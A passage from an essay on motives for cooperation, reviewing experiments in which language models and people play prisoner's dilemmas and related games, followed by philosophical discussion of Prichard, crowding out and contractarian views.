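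The models also had no shared rule for judging each other, so each had to interpret the records independently. In their written reasoning, they mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of cases. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with a shared rule, such as one of the leading eight. If cooperation then rose sharply, the problem would be disagreement about records rather than indifference to reputation.

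### Twenty-five models and an announced last round

Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. Each prompt contained the rules, the earlier moves and a request for the next one. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this.

The models behaved fairly similarly in auctions and in games where players gain by matching each other's choices. Their cooperation rates differed far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

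| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

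The overall rates are hard to compare because different models faced different opponents. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played against both each other and fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

This probably exaggerates some of the differences. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, cooperated 39.8% of the time, about 32 percentage points less than Opus 4.6. But Haiku's opponents had cooperated in only 50% of the rounds it was responding to, compared with 72% for Opus. If Opus had faced the same mix of moves as Haiku and responded at its usual rates, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time after the first round, which is about 12 points more than Haiku. The adjustment is rough, because Opus's own cooperation will have led some opponents to keep cooperating. GPT-5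 Nano's result is easier to interpret, because the model almost never cooperated, even with partners who had just done so.

### Does Claude value cooperation for itself?

The models differed most in the last round, when Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. Affonso suggests that cooperation is a "terminal value" for Claude, something it values for its own sake, while Gemini builds trust to exploit it, like the selfish player who imitates a reciprocator.

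The 57% is less striking when broken down by what the opponent had done. Opus usually cooperated after its opponent cooperated and almost never after its opponent defected. It played much like a tit for tat program, which can cooperate without valuing anything. If 59% of its opponents cooperated in round nine, the same habits would produce 57% cooperation in round ten. The published percentages fit 40 cooperative choices out of 72 in round nine and 41 out of 72 in round ten, so knowing that the game was about to end seems to have made no difference. However, Affonso's sample counts vary between sections of the paper, and one section gives far fewer games for the frontier models.

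An agent could still follow that pattern because it values fairness. A strong reciprocator would cooperate with kind partners in the last round and defect against hostile ones. Affonso points out that Claude mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning even then. But a model that learned from its training text that tit for tat is a good strategy might make the same moves and give similar explanations, without considering whether the strategy still had a purpose.

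Affonso concedes that Claude may not be inclined to apply backward induction. But a selfish player doesn't need backward induction to defect in the last round, and the prompt told Claude which round that was. Claude may not have treated this information as important, or earning points as its goal.

Gemini's behaviour also has a simpler explanation than a plan to exploit trust. Its opponents followed fixed strategies, and the best reply to tit for tat or grim trigger in a ten-round game is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. Those opponents had no beliefs about Gemini's motives, so this strategy didn't require deceiving them.

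A better test would have the same model play the same game twice, once with the last round announced and once with the end uncertain, and would report results separately for kind and hostile partners. It would also vary the goal. If Claude cooperated with kind partners in the last round because it cared about their welfare, telling it that the partner was a simple program should change its behavior more than telling it how many rounds were left.

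### How the prompt changes the answer

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was among the models that almost always defected in single-round games when told to maximise their own points. In Affonso's ten-round games, it cooperated 69% of the time overall and 32% in the last round.

Most of this difference probably comes from repetition. When Tewolde and colleagues repeated their prisoner's dilemma, the models achieved about 77% of the possible gain from cooperation. But repetition can't explain cooperation in an announced last round, where the difference in goals may matter more. Affonso's prompts presented a game and asked for a move, so the model had to decide for itself what counted as doing well. Even if Claude valued cooperation, it might set that aside when told to maximise points, as an honest person can bluff at poker.

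In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared how language models respond to kind and hostile partners. They adapted the instructions from an experiment on people, in which players chose between a green and a blue project over 20 rounds. Scripted partners played either a generous strategy or an extortionate one. The models also received a description of the partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown, and saw a picture of the partner's face after each round. For example, a cooperative partner looked happy after mutual cooperation, while a competitive one looked happy after exploiting the model.

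Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They cooperated 62% of the time with partners who had good reputations and 42% with those who had bad ones. Faces had no clear effect on the three models as a group, though Gemini responded to them.

The models therefore used information about a partner's reputation here, even though reputation worked badly in *CoopEval*. De Melo and colleagues gave the models a ready-made description of the partner's character, and a model's choices did not affect its own reputation with later partners. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, models had to interpret a list of moves and also protect their own records.

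Self-interest alone doesn't easily explain why the models refused to cooperate with extortioners, since giving in to an extortioner whose strategy never changes earns more in a long game. Twenty rounds may have been too few for that to happen, or the models may have been retaliating in the hope that the partner would change. Claude wrote in one explanation that it had to follow through with its punishment so that the partner wouldn't expect to get away with defecting again.

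The models again differed in the last round. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated with generous partners who had a good reputation. When their reputation was bad, it cooperated more if their faces showed cooperative emotions. All three models generally defected against extortionate partners.

Claude's result supports the view that its last-round cooperation depends on how its partner has behaved. Gemini's result shows how much the setting matters, since Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in Affonso's last round. A partner's good reputation gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate when the game is about to end. Gemini may have been rewarding good character, or it may have followed the cooperative description regardless of what it could gain. De Melo and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of its choice may be made up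 afterwards, so asking Gemini wouldn't show which explanation is right.

### Does more reasoning mean less cooperation?

Tewolde and colleagues report that two 2025 studies (Li and Shirado; Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) found that reasoning models are more likely to free-ride. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The finding makes sense for a single round, where careful reasoning about one's own payoff leads to defection.

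Later results complicate this. In single-round games run by Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash defected with or without reasoning, and the Qwen model, which isn't a reasoning model, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models. Affonso found that extended reasoning made little difference to cooperation in two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with it and 39.8% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without it.

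Reasoning may help a model identify when cooperation benefits it in repeated games. De Melo and colleagues also tested three older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in a "harmony game", where cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. Some of the older models' defections in other games may therefore have been mistakes. Reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference, because the newer models also differ in training and size, and they had to explain every choice in the main experiment.

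Small models can fail to respond to the incentives at all. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open models over 100 rounds. In the human comparison data, people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated every time in both conditions. Microsoft's Phi model reversed the human pattern, cooperating 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% when partners changed. The prompts told the models to act as people with limited ability to work out the best strategy, which may have affected the results. Still, cooperating regardless of the partner or the future isn't evidence of good strategy or good values.

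### Newer versions may behave differently

Developers have since released successors to the frontier models in all these studies, so Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are no longer their makers' most advanced models. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon.

Their successors may behave differently. In Affonso's study, cooperation by OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. All six models faced the same kinds of opponent, so these trends are more reliable than the comparison between Haiku and Opus. Even closely related versions can differ, as GPT-5.3 cooperated 23% of the time and GPT-5.4 48%.

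## Cooperating for its own sake compared with cooperating for advantage

Claude's cooperation in announced last rounds was hard to interpret because different motives can produce the same moves. Motives are easier to tell apart by what would remove them. Ana lost her reason to water the garden when the neighbour phoned, but Ben would have lost his only if he had stopped liking the neighbour.

### What makes each motive fail

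Some cooperation may depend on neither incentives nor affection. Imagine two monks in Tanya and Cinque's position. Their order trained them to give up personal attachments, so they aren't fond of each other. The order has since dissolved, so nobody will reward or punish them, and they will never meet again. But their training also convinced them that suffering matters equally whoever feels it, so each adds up the points for both of them. Staying silent gives a higher total whether the other stays silent (6 rather than 5) or confesses (5 rather than 2), so both stay silent.

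This motive is *identification*, in which an agent counts what happens to somebody else as happening to itself. It leads to the same choices as caring about the other player as much as oneself (w = 1), but it doesn't require warm feeling, so distance and unfamiliarity needn't weaken it.

Changes in the payoffs can still defeat this kind of cooperation. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator were 7 instead of 5, a monk who expected the other to stay silent would confess, because 7 points for one of them is more than the total of 6 they would get if both stayed silent. The monk who then served the long sentence might think he had been wronged. This cooperation also requires a limit on whom the monks identify with. If they don't mind whose suffering it is, they should arguably identify with the investigator too, who wants them to confess.

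The table compares how the three motives hold up.

| Circumstance | Incentives | Affection | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will find out | Fail | Holds | Holds |
| Both know it is the last round | Fail | Holds | Holds |
| Neither the partner nor anyone else can retaliate | Fail | Holds | Holds |
| The partner is a stranger or an enemy | Hold | Often fails | Depends on whom the agent identifies with |
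| The partner keeps defecting | Fail | May hold, at a loss | Holds, at a loss |
| Others copy whoever earns most | Hold if cooperating pays | May die out | May die out |

Affection and identification have much the same strengths and weaknesses, so the main contrast is between them and incentives. Incentives can get people who dislike each other to cooperate. Axelrod's best-known historical example is the Western Front in the First World War, where units that faced each other for weeks often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. These truces broke down when commanders ordered raids, because headquarters could check whether a raid had taken place.

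Most people have a mixture of motives, and a little concern for the partner makes incentives work better. Suppose a player values each of her partner's points at w of her own. By defecting on a grim trigger player she gains 2 − 3w once and loses 2 + 2w in every later round, so she does at least as well by cooperating when

δ ≥ (2 − 3w)/(4 − w).

The threshold falls from 50% with no concern to 44% at w = 0.1 and 33% at w = 0.25. Above w = 0.25, she would rather cooperate with a defector than defect against him, so her threat to defect for ever is no longer credible. A selfish partner who knows this can exploit her.

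### When a fine replaces goodwill

Adding an incentive can also weaken a motive that was already working. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes arrived late and forced a teacher to stay after closing time. According to their 1998 draft, they counted late parents for four weeks and then introduced a fine that lasted twelve weeks. The number of late parents rose significantly and didn't fall when the fine ended.

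*Is a Fine Still a Price?* describes a popular explanation in which the fine worked like a price. Parents had felt that they shouldn't impose on the teacher, but now they could buy extra care like any other service. Economists call this *crowding out*.

Suppose a parent would gain 5 points from arriving late but lose 6 to guilt. She arrives on time. If a fine of 3 points reduces her guilt to 1 point, she would lose only 4 points by being late, so she starts arriving late. A fine of 5 points would have kept her punctual, even with the same drop in guilt. A fine weakens deterrence whenever it is smaller than the guilt it removes. If the guilt doesn't return when the fine ends, she has less reason to be on time than she had before or during the fine.

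Gneezy and Rustichini offered a different explanation. The contract between parents and centres was incomplete, meaning it didn't cover everything that might happen, and the fine may have changed what parents believed about the consequences of lateness. A parent might have worried that if she was late, staff would resent her child or ask the family to leave. A modest fine would suggest that nothing so bad was likely, and she would still believe this after the fine ended. Such a parent had been punctual out of caution rather than goodwill, so the fine removed an incentive. Both explanations fit what happened, so the study is weaker evidence for crowding out than its fame suggests.

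Penalties often increase cooperation, as they did in Fehr and Gächter's public goods game. But their effect may depend partly on what people think they mean. People may see a fine from fellow contributors as disapproval, and a small, fixed charge from an institution as permission.

Goodwill can also persist without any visible effect, as in Dreber and colleagues' games, where selfish players cooperated too once the incentives were strong enough. To find out whether incentives have damaged goodwill, a researcher has to remove them, as Gneezy and Rustichini did.

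### Cooperating without checking the price

Incentives may even encourage people to stop calculating, as in Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak's model, where partners leave a player who checks how tempting it is to defect. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues looked for this behaviour in two experiments in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). In one, players could choose whether to find out exactly how much cooperating would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long players spent considering the cost. Players were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers saw players who did so as more trustworthy, and these players were in fact more trustworthy.

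Evidence for the result has since been mixed. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) repeated one central test from the study with 1,826 participants, up from 735, and found no significant effect.

Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, had more success. Each of 1,306 players had 10p and could give up part of it to help the victim of a cheat. Helping cost between nothing and 10p, and players could check the price before deciding. A second player then chose how much of another 10p to entrust to the first. The researchers tripled this amount, and the first player decided what share to return.

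Of the first players, 78% checked when the second player couldn't see whether they had, and 69% did when the second player could. Helpers who hadn't checked returned 49% of what they received, compared with 44% for those who had.

Observers entrusted 63% of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 61% to those who had, a difference that could be due to chance. Among participants who understood the rules best, the gap was wider (68% versus 63%) and statistically significant. Whether players helped mattered far more than how they decided. Those who didn't help received about 29% of the observers' money and returned at most about a fifth of it.

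These figures suggest only a small reward for not calculating. On average, helpers who hadn't checked would have kept about 9.7p from the second stage, and those who had checked about 10.3p, because the non-checkers' generosity lost them more than they gained from extra trust. People who act without calculating do seem somewhat more trustworthy, but in this game a player would have earned slightly more by not checking and then returning only as much as a checker, which would have left them with about 10.7p.

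### Do people cooperate by intuition?

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak suggested in 2012 that people's first impulse is often to cooperate. In daily life, people mostly deal with others they will meet again, so they form a habit of cooperating and carry it into situations where it doesn't benefit them. If they stop to think about an anonymous, one-shot game, they may notice that they would earn more by defecting.

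In one experiment, groups of four students each received $4 and decided how much to put into a common project. The researchers doubled the contributions and divided them equally, so each player got back half of her own contribution. Some players had to decide within ten seconds, while others had to wait at least ten. Among those who followed their timing rule, the hurried players contributed about 15 percentage points more.

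Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated this experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Among players who obeyed the time limit, the hurried ones again contributed about 10 points more, but when all players were counted, the hurried ones contributed 0.4 points less.

The contrast probably comes from which players followed the timing instructions. About 66% of the hurried players took too long, but only 7.5% of those told to wait answered too soon. Suppose a third of people decide quickly and contribute 60% of their money, the rest decide slowly and contribute 45%, and time pressure affects nobody. The average contribution is then 50% in both conditions. But if researchers drop everyone who broke the ten-second rule, they are comparing the quick third of one condition, at 60%, with nearly everyone in the other, at about 50%. They would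 find a difference of about 10 points even though time pressure had no effect.

This is strong evidence against the original interpretation, but it doesn't quite settle the question, because if most people ignore an instruction to hurry, the experiment can't show what would have happened if they had obeyed. Bouwmeester and colleagues also cite Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 51 studies that encouraged intuition in several ways. It found that intuition increased cooperation in games where defecting always pays more, though the results varied a great deal between studies. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018) reports results that favour intuitive cooperation, using tests designed to deal with missed deadlines.

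Even if the effect is real, it wouldn't show that people are kind by nature. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* describes intuitive cooperation as a successful habit that people apply too widely. According to *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, the same theory predicts that people who usually gain by defecting will defect intuitively. Such a habit resembles an intrinsic motive because it can lead people to cooperate even in last rounds or when nobody is watching. But it began as a response to incentives, and it may fade when they change. That could partly explain why cooperation in Dal Bó's one-shot games fell to about 9% after some practice.

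### Prichard's objection

Many philosophers have tried to show that doing one's duty is also in one's interest. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, Prichard (1912) argued that this answers the wrong question, even if it encourages people to do their duty.

Prichard imagines someone who notices how much he gives up to meet his obligations and asks why he should keep his engagements when he will lose by it. Prichard thinks Plato, Mill and many others answered by trying to show that moral conduct would make such a person happier. Even if they succeed, he says, this "only makes us want to keep" our engagements. It doesn't tell the person whether he is obliged to keep them, which is what he wanted to know. If Ana has promised to water the garden, the prospect of help with her tomatoes may make her more willing to do it, but it isn't what obliges her.

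Prichard also denies that obligations come from the good results of keeping them. When people believe they should repay a debt, it isn't because the money will make the creditor more comfortable, and sometimes justice requires an act with worse results than the alternative. He holds that anyone who knows the relevant facts can see an obligation directly, much as one can see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. Argument is useful for supplying missing facts. For example, you may not see why you should give somebody a present until you remember that he did you a kindness. Prichard thinks that once you know this, no further proof is possible or necessary. Hurka (2010), in *Underivative Duty*, summarises Prichard's view as being that one ought to do what one morally ought to do just because one morally ought to do it.

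In *Duty and Interest*, a later piece reprinted in *Moral Writings*, Prichard (2002) adds that anyone who ties duty to self-interest must accept that our only duty is to benefit ourselves. A promise would then stop binding Ana as soon as keeping it was no longer in her interest.

Prichard doesn't condemn people who cooperate for advantage. He thinks an act's rightness doesn't depend on its motive, so someone who pays his bills only because he fears the county court has still done what he ought to do. Prichard has a fair point about the kind of reason advantage provides. But if Hume's knave looks at all the facts and reports that he sees no obligation, Prichard can say he is mistaken but can't prove it to him.

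### Can morality last without self-interest?

Contractarians find this unsatisfactory. Gauthier thought that people must be able to accept a moral constraint in light of their own aims. Otherwise, those who stop believing in duties independent of anyone's aims will see no reason to obey. Binmore thinks a society's rules can last only if they form an equilibrium, because no outsider enforces them. Police officers and judges have interests too.

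Competition could reduce the share of people who cooperate at a loss if each generation tends to copy high earners. In Mao and colleagues' month-long experiment, about 40% of players were resilient cooperators, and they earned less than the rest. Suppose they earn 5% less, and each generation copies members of the previous one in proportion to their earnings. The resilient cooperators' share would then fall from 40% to below 10% in about 35 generations. Cooperation collapsed at roughly that level in Mao's simulations. No such decline occurred during the experiment, because players kept their own habits instead of copying the highest earners. People also learn their values from parents and friends, who may not be the highest earners, so the decline could be much slower or might not occur.

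Rules based on self-interest may also break down once people stop needing each other. And a stable rule isn't necessarily good, since the hypothetical rule that made every member of a group throw away points would pass Binmore's test.

The contractarians are probably right that a morality is at risk if it requires people to keep losing to less scrupulous competitors. But this doesn't defeat Prichard's objection. If people would stop keeping promises without a reward, that is a good reason to arrange one, but it doesn't show that the reward is what makes breaking a promise wrong. A duty can also exist without being stable. For example, people may have a duty not to bury poison that will harm only distant generations.

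### Coming to care because it pays

Some philosophers take a middle position, in which an agent has selfish reasons to acquire unselfish motives. Hume recommended benevolence partly because it wins people's goodwill, and Frank argued that a person who would feel guilty about cheating makes a more attractive partner.

There is nothing contradictory about this. A woman might join a choir to meet people and come to love singing. If all her friends then left, she might still go every week. Her love of singing isn't insincere just because she first joined to meet people. Similarly, Ana might start watering the garden for the sake of her tomatoes and grow fond of her neighbour over several summers. Her motive would have changed if she kept watering after the phone call.

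She couldn't make herself care just by deciding to, but she could put herself in situations where people tend to start caring. Something similar seems to have happened in the trenches. Axelrod describes a German soldier who, after an unexpected bombardment, called across to apologise, said he hoped nobody was hurt and blamed the Prussian artillery. The truce had begun because both sides gained from it, but he seems to have felt responsible for keeping it.

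The new motive has to be hard to switch off. If Ana regularly asks whether her fondness is still worth having and drops it when it isn't, she is back to cooperating for advantage. If she doesn't ask, caring will sometimes leave her worse off. She can work out in advance that the motive is worth having on average, but not that it will be worth having in every case.

Even Prichard thinks a person can have an obligation to pursue this kind of self-improvement, such as overcoming his own greed or timidity, because nobody else can change his character directly. But he would say the obligation comes from the person's relation to his own character, not from what he will gain.

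A more practical difficulty is that an agent choosing its motives purely for advantage would want to care only about useful partners. People can't control their sympathies that precisely. Someone who has learned to sympathise with her trading partners may also feel for a neighbour who is too ill to return a favour, and this protects people whom self-interest would ignore. An agent that could edit its motives exactly would have no selfish reason to care about them.
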